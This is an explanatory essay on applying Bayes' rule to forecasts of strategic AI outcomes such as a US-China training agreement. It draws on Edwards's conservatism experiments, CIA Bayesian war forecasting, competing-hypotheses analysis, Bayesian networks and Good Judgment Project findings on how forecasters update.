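# Updating probabilistic forecasts of strategic AI outcomes as evidence arrives

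## What is being forecast, and what Bayes' rule asks of a revision

A probabilistic forecast gives an event a probability between 0 and 100% rather than a yes or a no. Anyone who follows a question for months or years will change that probability many times as news comes in. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem, is the standard theory of how far a given piece of evidence should move it. Forecasters now try to apply the rule to the future of artificial intelligence, where the most important events are large, slow and hard to define.

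A strategic outcome is a development large enough to change the position of states, companies or humanity as a whole. It is usually years away, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether it happened.

Anyone forecasting an AI agreement between the United States and China has to know which kind of agreement would count. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* separates a dialogue meant to reduce risk from a negotiation aimed at mutual limits, like an arms control deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a demanding set of limits. A coalition led by the two countries would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training, the process in which developers build a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, while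 people kept access to the safe applications they already have. Two much weaker steps from 2026 could also pass for an agreement, though neither limits training. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and Donald Trump told reporters the same day that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

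Another strategic outcome is a decisive lead, in which one state gets so far ahead in AI that its rivals can no longer catch up or resist. Even the present position is disputed. *US restricts compute before 2026?*, a page on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, listed a question about the size of the American lead at the start of 2027. The forecasts were roughly two months on each of three measures, including a set of AI research tasks and a set of hard mathematics problems. Trump claimed a lead of at least a year in the remarks CBS News reported. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither comes with an estimate of how many months would be decisive.

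AI research would be automated if AI systems built better AI systems with little or no human help. On Metaculus, a dozen forecasters put the date when AIs become capable of developing AI software at 10 April 2027. A system might have that capability long before a laboratory could do without its researchers.

Forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and organisers score them, mostly use much tidier questions. One question on Good Judgment Open (2025), a public tournament site, was when the United States and China would next reach an agreement. The four possible answers were spans of dates. The resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question, counted any signed agreement or a joint statement like the one the two countries had issued in May 2025, provided both governments publicly acknowledged the agreement. The organisers closed the question as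 of 11 June 2025, when the crowd gave the correct answer, "Before 25 July 2025", a probability of 51%. The process took weeks, and an outsider could check the result.

Platforms do try to put strategic outcomes in this form. Metaculus also asked whether the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029, and the forecast stood at 9%. The date is exact, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an "agreement" and what counts as a "limit".

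### The rule in odds form

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance to an agreement limiting the scale of AI training within the next 24 months. This is the prior, the probability before the new evidence. Then the two governments open formal talks on how to verify the size of each other's training runs. The forecaster thinks such talks are three times as likely if an agreement is coming as they are if it isn't. Bayes' rule determines how far the forecast should move from 20%.

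Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability after the evidence. A likelihood is the probability of seeing the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood if the outcome is coming divided by the likelihood if it is not. Here the ratio is 3, so odds of 1 to 4 become odds of 3 to 4. The corresponding probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 3/7, or 43%.

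Counting cases shows why this works. With a 20% chance of an agreement, 20 of 100 possible futures contain one and 80 do not. If talks open in 60% of the futures with an agreement and 20% of those without one, again a ratio of 3, they open in 12 futures of the first kind and 16 of the second. Once talks have opened, the forecaster must be in one of those 28 futures, and 12 of them, or 43%, contain an agreement.

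Evidence that is three times as probable with the outcome as without it therefore does not triple a 20% forecast to 60%. Evidence raises a forecast only if it fits the outcome better than it fits the alternative. For example, an agreement on training would very likely come after something like the incident channel of September 2026, but the channel is weaker evidence of an agreement than this suggests, because both governments had other reasons to want one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two rivals who each see AI as a strategic advantage and each fear a cyberattack or a crisis that neither intended. If the channel had an 80% chance with an agreement on the way and a 70% chance without, the ratio is 8/7, and the forecast rises from 20% to about 22%.

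The same step becomes an addition if the forecaster works with logarithms of the odds, or log-odds. In base 2, where adding one unit doubles the odds, odds of 1 to 4 are −2 and a likelihood ratio of 3 is +1.58. The sum is −0.42, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 4, as before. A given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the forecaster starts, but the change in percentage points varies a lot. A ratio of 3 raises 50% to 75%, but raises 1% only to about 3%.

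Adding makes a series of evidence easy to handle, but a forecaster who gives each item its full separate weight may count the same event twice. The likelihood ratio for each new item has to allow for the items already counted. If talks open on Monday and a minister praises them on Tuesday, the praise was nearly certain once the talks had opened, whether or not an agreement follows, so it should add almost nothing.

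### Why belief should not drift on average

In 72 of the 100 futures, no talks open, and 8 of those 72 contain an agreement, so a forecaster who sees no talks should lower the forecast to 11%. Before learning whether talks open, the forecaster has a 28% chance of moving up to 43% and a 72% chance of moving down to 11%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is exactly 20%.

This holds for any prior and any evidence. In the words of the essay *Update Yourself Incrementally*, the "weighted mean of your expected posterior probability must equal your prior probability". Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) bases an argument for Bayesian reasoning on the same idea: once someone has fully specified the possible accounts of the world and assigned them probabilities, merely thinking about data that might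 arrive adds no information and should not change those probabilities. So a forecaster who says "20% now, but on average I expect to be at 40% by spring" is incoherent, meaning that these forecasts break the laws of probability. Whatever justifies expecting 40% is already known, so today's forecast should already reflect it.

The rule constrains the average of future beliefs, but not which direction of change is most probable. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, gives the example of a forecaster who put Emmanuel Macron's chance of re-election at 60% in early 2022. The next piece of news will probably favour Macron. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, the average stays at 60% as long as good news is twice as probable as bad. Such forecasts will often drift upward, and an onlooker could have guessed the more probable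 direction each time. Lewis was responding to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that slow, predictable drift in crowd forecasts was a sign of poor updating. On a single question, such drift is only weak evidence of that. Slow updating does exist, but showing it requires a record over many questions, for instance one in which events given an 80% chance happen 90% of the time.

Bayes' rule also allows large moves, as long as they are proportionately rare. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian can go from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time. A forecast that starts at 20% has at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching 80%, since otherwise its average later value would exceed 20%.

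Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. Under Bayes' rule, if a question eventually gets an answer, expected movement must equal the initial uncertainty. Their example is a person who watches two coin tosses and wants to know if both will be heads. The belief starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16.

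For a forecast that starts at 20%, the squared changes should add up to 0.16 on average by the time the question resolves, whether they come as many small revisions or a few large ones. The discussion thread *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* works through the extremes for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the forecast always moves by one percentage point, it takes 1,600 steps on average to get from 20% to 0 or 100%. One reply gives the opposite case, a 50% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years, with no warning before it strikes. The forecast then changes by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and it moves by more than one point in a week at most once, when the catastrophe arrives. Both patterns are coherent, and which is more realistic depends on how evidence arrives. A treaty that has to pass through summits and drafts should produce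 many small signals, while a secret laboratory breakthrough may produce hardly any.

### Silence and deadlines

The forecast fell from 20% to 11% because something did not happen. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the same averaging rule, says that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. That evidence is stronger the more confidently the forecaster expected to see something. Suppose talks on verification had only a 6% chance of happening if an agreement was coming and a 2% chance if not. Seeing talks would still multiply the odds of an agreement by 3, but not seeing them would lower the forecast only from 20% to about 19%, because talks were unlikely either way.

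Many strategic questions are about whether an event will happen before a set date, and each month that passes without the event leaves less time for it. The simplest model is a constant hazard, which means the event has the same chance of happening in every month that begins without it. If the chance of an agreement within 24 months is 20%, the chance of getting through all 24 without one is 0.8, and the chance of getting through the first 12 is the square root of 0.8, or 0.894. After a year without an agreement, the chance of one in the remaining 12 months is 1 − 0.894, or about 10.6%, down from 20% at the start.

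| Months passed with no agreement | Chance of one before the deadline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 15.4% |
| 12 | 10.6% |
| 18 | 5.4% |
| 23 | 0.9% |

The forecast still follows the averaging rule. At the start, there is a 10.6% chance that the agreement arrives in the first year and the forecast rises to 100%, and an 89.4% chance that it doesn't and the forecast falls to 10.6%. The average forecast after a year is therefore 20%. Lewis gives this as the reason experienced forecasters keep lowering their forecasts on such questions "for the passage of time". They would be wrong to drop to zero early to avoid these repeated updates.

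The decline depends on the fixed deadline. If the question were whether an agreement would come within 24 months of each new forecast, a constant hazard would keep the forecast at 20%. A constant hazard is also a doubtful assumption for a treaty. If the only realistic occasion for signing is a summit in month 20, a year without an agreement should barely lower the forecast. If the forecaster is unsure of the hazard, the forecast falls a little faster, because a year without an agreement also suggests that the hazard was low all along. A forecaster who thinks a 40% chance over the two years and no chance at all are equally likely also starts at 20%, but ends the first year at 9.8% if no agreement has come.

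### Scoring the forecasts

Once a question has an answer, organisers usually grade the forecasts with a score that comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts to suit the grading scheme instead of saying what they thought would happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove the temptation. It squares the gap between each possible answer's probability and what happened (1 if that answer came true, 0 if not), adds up the squares, and averages the totals over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. The crowd on Good Judgment Open, with 51% on the right span of dates and 35%, 11% and about 3% on the others, gets 0.38.

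For yes-or-no questions, many people now count only the "yes" side when calculating a Brier score, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* does. This halves every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2. Anyone comparing scores from two studies has to check which scale each one used.

To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes p but reports q. On the 0 to 1 scale the score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The forecaster's own expectation of it works out as

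p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. If a forecaster believes the probability is 20%, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16. Rounding down to zero raises the expected score to 0.20, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25. Yates calls scoring rules with this property "proper", and the Brier score is by far the most widely used measure of how well a collection of forecasts matched events.

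The Brier score also helps identify a kind of false success that is common in arguments about AI. Lewis describes ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one bold forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the bold forecaster was closer to the truth and saw the crowd move his way. Yet he scores 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180 on the 0 to 2 scale, where lower is better, because his one miss hurts his score more than the nine small gains help it.

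The first term in the formula, p(1 − p), is the quantity that Augenblick and Rabin call uncertainty, so good updating and good scores are closely tied. In the example of the talks, a forecaster at 20% expects a score of 0.160. Learning whether talks have opened lowers the expected score to 0.140. The difference of 0.020 equals the average squared change in belief that the news will cause, so evidence that cannot change the forecast does not improve the expected score.

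Forecasts of strategic outcomes are hard to evaluate because their scores arrive late and one at a time. A 20% forecast of a US-China agreement will score 0.04 if there is no agreement and 0.64 if there is one, and a single score cannot separate skill from luck. Meanwhile, the forecaster must keep revising the forecast using likelihoods that nobody has measured.

People who work on such questions use four broad approaches. Advocates of calculation want forecasters to write down a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and use it to calculate the revised probability. Others, supported by tournament results, trust practised judgement, with frequent revisions that are mostly small. Many scenario planners choose not to assign probabilities to futures, and instead test whether a plan would survive in a few contrasting ones. Some would combine the methods, using horizon scanning (the organised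 search for early signs of change) to gather evidence and Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the scenarios.

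## The case for calculating each update

Advocates of calculation argue that people can usually tell how strongly a single piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, but are bad at combining many pieces. They therefore think a forecaster should judge each piece separately and combine the judgements arithmetically.

### Conservatism in a bag of poker chips

In the 1960s, Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, used bags of poker chips to make the case for calculating each update. In the best-known version, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. When the experimenter asks for the probability that this is the mostly red bag, people typically say 70 to 80%, but the correct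 answer is 97%.

Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving four red chips and a likelihood ratio of 7/3 to the fourth power, or about 30. Odds of 1 to 1 therefore become about 30 to 1. A single red chip would have moved them to 7 to 3, which is 70%, so anyone who says 70% after all 12 draws has updated only as much as one red chip justifies.

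People revise their opinions in the right direction, but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), an older paper that Cambridge University Press put online that year, estimates that it takes roughly two to five observations to change someone's opinion as much as one should.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found the same pattern with several kinds of bag, though the shortfall was smaller when each chip carried less information. In bags with a 60/40 split, drawing 25 more chips of one colour than the other should raise a 50% prior above 99.99%. Edwards (1966) says in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, that people answered 80 to 90%. Rewards for accuracy improved the answers, but they still fell short.

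People may update too little because they misjudge how strong the evidence from each chip is, or because they judge it correctly but fail to combine the chips. An experiment that Edwards ran with Lawrence Phillips and William Hays supported the second explanation. They gave students the prior probabilities and the likelihoods as numbers, so the students only had to combine them. The students answered between 50% and 75% when Bayes' rule gave 95%, and might answer 15% when it gave 1%.

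Critics in the 1970s suspected that the laboratory setting had produced the conservatism. Chips are what they appear to be and each draw is independent of the last, whereas news reports repeat one another and are sometimes false. Someone who has learned to discount the news will seem too cautious when judging draws from a bag of chips. If the critics were right, conservatism partly and roughly corrects for the faults of real evidence, and a machine that removes it must correct for them some other way.

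### Experts judge, a machine multiplies

Edwards proposed dividing the work in a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP. One group would filter incoming reports and put them into a standard form. A second group, the experts, would supply likelihood ratios. A computer would multiply the ratios and show the current probability of each hypothesis to a commander, who could overrule an absurd result. With five hypotheses and 100 reports, the experts would supply 400 ratios, four for each report, but each ratio would be a small, manageable job.

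Edwards did not worry much about prior probabilities, because he expected a military system to receive so much data that the priors would soon stop mattering. He was less sure about letting the experts see the probabilities as the computer updated them. An expert who sees the probability of war rising may start to read each new report as a sign of war, and the computer then counts old evidence a second time. One of Edwards's experiments suggested that the experts should not see the updated probabilities.

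The main experiment was set in an imaginary 1975. The researchers wrote a 50-page history of the preceding decade, in which China had beaten Russia in a border war and NATO had collapsed, so that several new wars looked plausible. Participants played duty officers in the Pentagon basement. They received reports from an early-warning radar, reconnaissance satellites and an intelligence service, and had to consider six hypotheses: four specific attacks, some other major conflict, and continued peace. Edwards deliberately made the reports inconclusive, because any decent system does well with good data.

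In PIP the computer combined the participants' ratios, while in three other systems the participants combined the evidence in their heads. Edwards designed one of these three to resemble existing practice as closely as he could. In *Probabilistic information processing systems*, Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968) reported that evidence that produced odds of 99 to 1 (99%) in PIP produced odds of only 4.5 to 1 (82%) in the best of the other systems.

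A more confident answer is better only if it is right, and the researchers had invented the world in this experiment, so there was no right answer to check against. Edwards did not want to score the systems against a truth that the scenario writers had simply declared, so he compared how much evidence each system needed to reach a conclusion that all of them eventually reached. A system that overreacted to everything would also do well on that measure. A smaller laboratory experiment provides better evidence, because the researchers could calculate the correct odds. Multiplying people's likelihood ratios gave odds that were roughly as extreme as they should have been, sometimes more and sometimes less, and far more accurate than the odds people stated directly.

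### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1967 the Central Intelligence Agency tried the method on a question whose answer it already knew. *A Theorem for Prediction*, by the agency analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes the exercise, which replayed the evidence of 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The starting odds, for January 1962, were 10 to 1 against a shipment. The Soviet Union had never sent such missiles to another country, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba.

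Zlotnick then gave each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating between 0 and 1. The ratio was raised to the power of the rating, which pulled the ratio of a doubtful report towards 1. A Cuban source, Che Guevara by one account, hinted that in September Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases. Zlotnick gave this report a ratio of 1.5 in favour of missiles and a reliability of 0.5, so it multiplied the odds by 1.5 to the power 0.5, or 1.22. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow counted slightly against missiles, with a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8. They multiplied the odds by 0.86, so the two pieces of evidence together barely changed the forecast.

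By mid-September the calculation gave odds of 3 to 1 against missiles, which supported that month's official estimate. By the end of the first week of October it gave even odds. The evidence had shifted the odds almost as much in those three weeks as in the previous eight months. Anyone doing the calculation at the time would have seen the odds moving quickly soon after the estimate came out.

The 1967 replay is weaker support than it looks, because everyone who worked on it knew that the missiles had arrived, and a little hindsight in each ratio would be enough to produce the rise. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. The evidence had a combined ratio of 10, so an analyst who began at 100 to 1 against would still have been at 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick expected this problem to be common, since even a huge collection effort had produced evidence on comparatively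 few subjects. He suggested that analysts could report how far the evidence had shifted the odds since a given date, and that they should run the calculation several times with different ratios. He saw the method as a check on ordinary analysis and did not expect it to become a replacement.

Zlotnick later made the most persuasive version of this case in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. An analyst using the rule supposes each hypothesis true in turn and asks how likely the evidence would then be. Nobody asks the analyst whether war is coming, so the analyst has no earlier opinion to defend. Defenders of the method answer the complaint that two analysts will never agree on the exact ratio of these likelihoods by arguing that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, but the disagreement is harder to see.

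Zlotnick also described two difficulties that matter a great deal for slow strategic questions. The first is that evidence loses value over time. In the summer of 1962, for example, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but governments change their minds, so such an assurance becomes weaker evidence as the months pass. Over a long period, somebody has to review the old likelihood ratios and decide which still hold, whereas Edwards had counted it an advantage that the machine could process a report once and then discard it.

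The other difficulty is that some evidence may change the outcome as well as reveal it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of missiles in Cuba. He was trying to prevent the shipment, and if the warning worked, the odds of missiles should have fallen. Someone applying Bayes' rule mechanically might instead raise them, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if missiles were coming. An American president's declaration that the country will not slow down AI poses the same problem, because it is a sign of policy and may also influence what China does next. Zlotnick's solution was to suppose that the odds were even before the statement and ask what they would be after it. Multiplying even odds by the likelihood ratio gives the ratio itself, so the answer can go straight into the formula. The drawback is that the analyst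 is again judging the hypothesis directly, which the method was supposed to avoid.

### Live forecasts of war

The agency also tested the method on a question that was still open. In August 1969 some intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. On 30 August six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the probability of an attack in September, and their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports how these forecasts changed as the analysts revised them by two methods in parallel.

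Every week each analyst gave a new intuitive probability of war and listed the past week's events that had influenced them, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then estimated the probability that each event had really occurred, and how probable the event would be if war was coming and if it was not. A version of Bayes' rule turned these numbers into a second forecast, which became the prior for the following week.

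For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability of war was always below the intuitive one. No attack came, so their calculated forecasts were more accurate. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, the calculated forecasts were even higher than the intuitive ones.

The six analysts all forecast the same event, so this was one test, not six. Any procedure that lowered their probabilities would have looked good that September, and an analyst who wrote 0% every week would have beaten both methods. Fisk therefore did not claim to have proved that the method produces accurate forecasts.

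He was impressed by the record it left, which he called "a kind of accounting system". Before the experiment, the analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, anyone could see where they differed. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking that month, one analyst treated the visit as strong evidence against war and another treated it as irrelevant. An official who had to decide whether to issue a warning could see that disagreement and question both analysts.

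In 1973 CIA director William Colby told the agency's political analysts to experiment with unconventional methods. Richards Heuer, who headed the division that ran such projects, writes in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (1978) that the first major project was to estimate the probability of war with Bayes' rule, and that Colby had suggested it himself. The project produced regular reports on three possible conflicts: a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between China and the Soviet Union, and a war between Israel and its neighbours.

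In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Schweitzer describes the routine analysts used for the Middle East. On the first day of each round, the analysts submitted any evidence they thought relevant, in a sentence or two per item. A coordinator sent everyone the combined list the same day. By the next day, each analyst, working alone, had judged how likely each item was under four hypotheses about the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack on Israel, an Israeli attack on an Arab state, and an Egyptian withdrawal from the disengagement agreement. Maps and printing took two more days.

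Schweitzer's worked example simplifies this to two hypotheses. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria. Then the Israeli finance minister says on the radio that the economy is one of "war and scarcity". The analyst puts the chance of such a remark at 99% if an attack is planned and 80% if it isn't. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.24, which raises the forecast from 10% to 12%.

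Most people would rightly ignore a remark like that, but a machine adds it to the total. Ten independent items of the same strength would raise the forecast from 10% to 48%. The main attraction of calculation is that weak evidence no one would act on separately can add up to a warning. The main danger is that errors in the estimates add up too. If the analyst should have said 95% where he said 80%, the true ratio is 1.04, and ten such items justify raising the forecast only to 14%. Few people could say with confidence whether 80% or 95% was right for a finance minister's remark.

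The routine needed a lot of maintenance. Because the question always covered the next 30 days, the coordinators dropped old evidence, recalculated from the original intuitive probabilities, and occasionally updated those too. They told analysts never to enter a probability of zero, because no later evidence could raise it. A few analysts who disliked the direction of their forecast chose ratios to push it back. The coordinators stopped putting names on the calculated lines and added a separate chart where analysts could publish their hunches under their names.

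Schweitzer reports that the calculated forecasts moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuitive ones, and generally moved further from 50%. The analysts found this unsettling at first, though most later agreed with the result. None of the conflicts broke out during the periods the reports covered. The Vietnamese series dealt with the dry season of 1974, a year before the offensive that ended the war. The method had again correctly forecast peace, and Schweitzer accepted that nobody could know its predictive value until it had been tested on an actual war.

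### Why the method stayed marginal

Schweitzer and Heuer wrote while the work was still under way, so neither explains how it ended, but both describe the problems that limited it. The reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, which was too slow for a crisis. Some analysts needed constant retraining to think in probabilities. The Middle East series stopped in June 1976 because attention had moved to the civil conflict in Lebanon, where its four hypotheses were not useful.

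The project had also depended on the director's support. Heuer recalls that being able to say the director liked the work "opened many doors—and minds". Many country specialists were sceptical or hostile at the start. They usually thought afterwards that the exercise had been worthwhile, but most of the agency's work continued as before. Readers wanted to know what would happen in Yugoslavia after Tito, or what Communist ministers would mean for Italy, and Heuer thought the narrative essay would remain the dominant form for such questions. *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* (Heuer, 1979) gives the Middle East work one chapter among several on other methods, including one on Rhodesia in which experts estimated how each event would change the chances of the others.

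Schweitzer's conditions for using Bayes' rule suggest where it might work on AI. The possible answers must be distinct and specific, there must be plenty of evidence, and the outcome must give advance signs. An attack within 30 days meets these conditions fairly well, because armies have to move before they fight. An agreement to limit AI training should give advance signs too, but they may come months apart, and a forecaster with only six items of evidence will end up close to the prior. A decisive lead is harder still to forecast this way, because the states involved have strong reasons to hide the signs.

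### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer later developed a simpler procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses, which needs no probabilities. It reached a wide readership through the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which republished articles written for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986.

The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst discards items that fit every hypothesis equally well, however striking they seem, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Before finishing, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items and lists future events that would change it.

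Every step has a counterpart in Bayes' rule. An item that fits all the hypotheses equally has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change their probabilities. Ranking the hypotheses by their number of "inconsistent" marks gives the same order as Bayes' rule if all the hypotheses start with the same probability, the items are independent, and each mark divides a hypothesis's odds by some fixed number, say 5.

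Those assumptions also make the simple version lose information. It ignores base rates, so a rare event and a common one can tie. Unless the analyst adds weights, a fact that counts slightly against a hypothesis is treated the same as one that nearly rules it out. Weak evidence is lost too. The finance minister's remark is consistent with both war and peace, so it drops out of the table. Ten more like it would also drop out, although under Bayes' rule they would raise the probability from 10% to 48%. Someone who doubts that any analyst can tell 80% from 95% may see this as an advantage of the table.

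### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network shows how items bear on one another, which multiplying ratios for separate items does not. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

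Take the earlier example of a 20% chance that the United States and China are heading for an agreement to limit AI training. A second node is whether a serious AI accident has recently frightened both governments, perhaps in secret, with a 25% chance. For simplicity, assume that neither affects the other. Arrows run from both to a third node, whether talks on verification open. The probabilities that talks open, invented for illustration, are these:

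| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for an agreement | 75% | 55% |
| Not heading for one | 65% | 5% |

An accident is no evidence by itself about whether an agreement is on the way, but it changes how strongly talks point to one. Averaged over the chance of an accident, talks have, as before, a 60% probability if an agreement is on the way and 20% if not, so the forecast of an agreement rises from 20% to 43% when talks open. If the forecaster then learns that there was an accident, the forecast falls back to 22%, because the accident would probably have led to talks even without an agreement on the way (a 65% probability, against 75% with one). If the forecaster instead learns that there was no accident, the probabilities of talks are 55% with an agreement on the way and 5% without, a likelihood ratio of 11, and the forecast rises to 73%.

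The network makes such reasoning explicit and does the arithmetic, but it requires many numbers. A yes-or-no node with two arrows pointing to it needs four probabilities, and one with ten arrows needs 1,024. A computer can estimate them from historical data, but someone has to make them up for a treaty that has no precedent. Leaving out an arrow is also a judgement. A real accident might well make an agreement more likely, in which case the fall to 22% would be wrong.

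Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested networks on a far larger scale, though for a different task. The data were 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a US government forecasting tournament. A typical question asked whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The networks used up to four inputs to predict whether the event would happen: the probability a person had given, how far it was from the crowd's forecast, how many days remained, and how accurate the person had been on earlier questions.

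Martin compared the networks with a formula that pooled the crowd's forecasts. The formula used the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often. Martin scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case in which the event happened above one in which it did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The pooled forecast scored 0.985 and the best network 0.940. Networks that learned how their inputs depended on one another did no better than networks that assumed the inputs were independent. Martin suspects that the networks lost information because their inputs were sorted into a few coarse bins, and that the crowd forecast already contained most of what the other inputs could add.

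The result counts against using a network to improve on a well-pooled crowd. It does not test whether Edwards was right, because these networks combined people's forecasts rather than weighing evidence about the world. They had no nodes for elections or troop movements, and nobody estimated how likely an event would be if a hypothesis were true.

The pooling formula does, however, correct for excessive caution. After averaging the forecasts, it multiplies the log-odds by 1.5, which turns 80% into 89%. A crowd's average can be too cautious even if no member is, because each person knows only part of the evidence. The correction still does some of what Edwards wanted from his machine, but it adjusts the final number once instead of applying a likelihood ratio for every report.

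## The case for revising by judgement, often and in small steps

Supporters of practised judgement think a forecaster should review the news often, estimate the probability afresh each time, and change the forecast whenever the estimate changes. Base rates and some arithmetic help, but the forecaster doesn't have to write down a likelihood ratio for every report. Supporters argue that keeping to a first judgement ignores later evidence, while a formula depends on guessed ratios and on somebody noticing which reports repeat one another. They think a skilled forecaster can weigh complicated evidence as a whole, and that regularly scoring forecasts shows which forecasters can do this.

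The main support for this view comes from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament-winning team whose data Martin later used to test Bayesian networks.

### The habits of accurate forecasters

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues) analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters worked alone and could revise whenever they liked. The organisers scored each person's latest number every day, so an out-of-date forecast kept hurting their score. The main analysis covers 515 people who revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

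The study separates three habits. Frequency is the number of forecasts a person makes on a question, counting the first one and every change. Magnitude is the average size of the changes. Confirmation is the share of forecasts that repeat the previous number. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by a set date, later re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. The frequency is 3, the magnitude is 28 percentage points (the average of 20 and 36), and one forecast in four is a confirmation.

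"Frequent" updating here means only a few revisions per question. The average person made two forecasts per question, so revised once, by about 20 points. Superforecasters, whom the organisers picked from the top 2% each season and put into teams, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points on average.

A habit might look good only because of a few lucky questions, so the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. All three habits predicted accuracy. An untrained forecaster with average habits would have a Brier score of 0.36 on the 0 to 2 scale. The table gives the predicted score for someone one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two.

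| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that are confirmations | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The gap in scores is larger between people who differ in both habits. Those who revised often and in small steps scored 0.29, while those who revised rarely and in large steps scored 0.43.

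Small steps and frequent revisions seem to be associated with accuracy for different reasons. People who took small steps were already more accurate in their first forecasts. Someone who starts at 22% when the evidence supports 20% has less to correct than someone who starts at 60%. Frequent revisers' first forecasts were no more accurate than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. They also followed more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. People who took small steps did not read more news than others, but they did better on tests of reasoning.

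So a small average step is largely a sign that the forecaster's first estimate was about right. Someone whose first estimate was wrong cannot get the same accuracy by revising it slowly. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) make the same distinction in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, where they review signs of forecasting skill. They describe the relationships between these signs and skill as correlational, and recommend the signs mainly to organisers choosing forecasters and less to forecasters hoping to improve.

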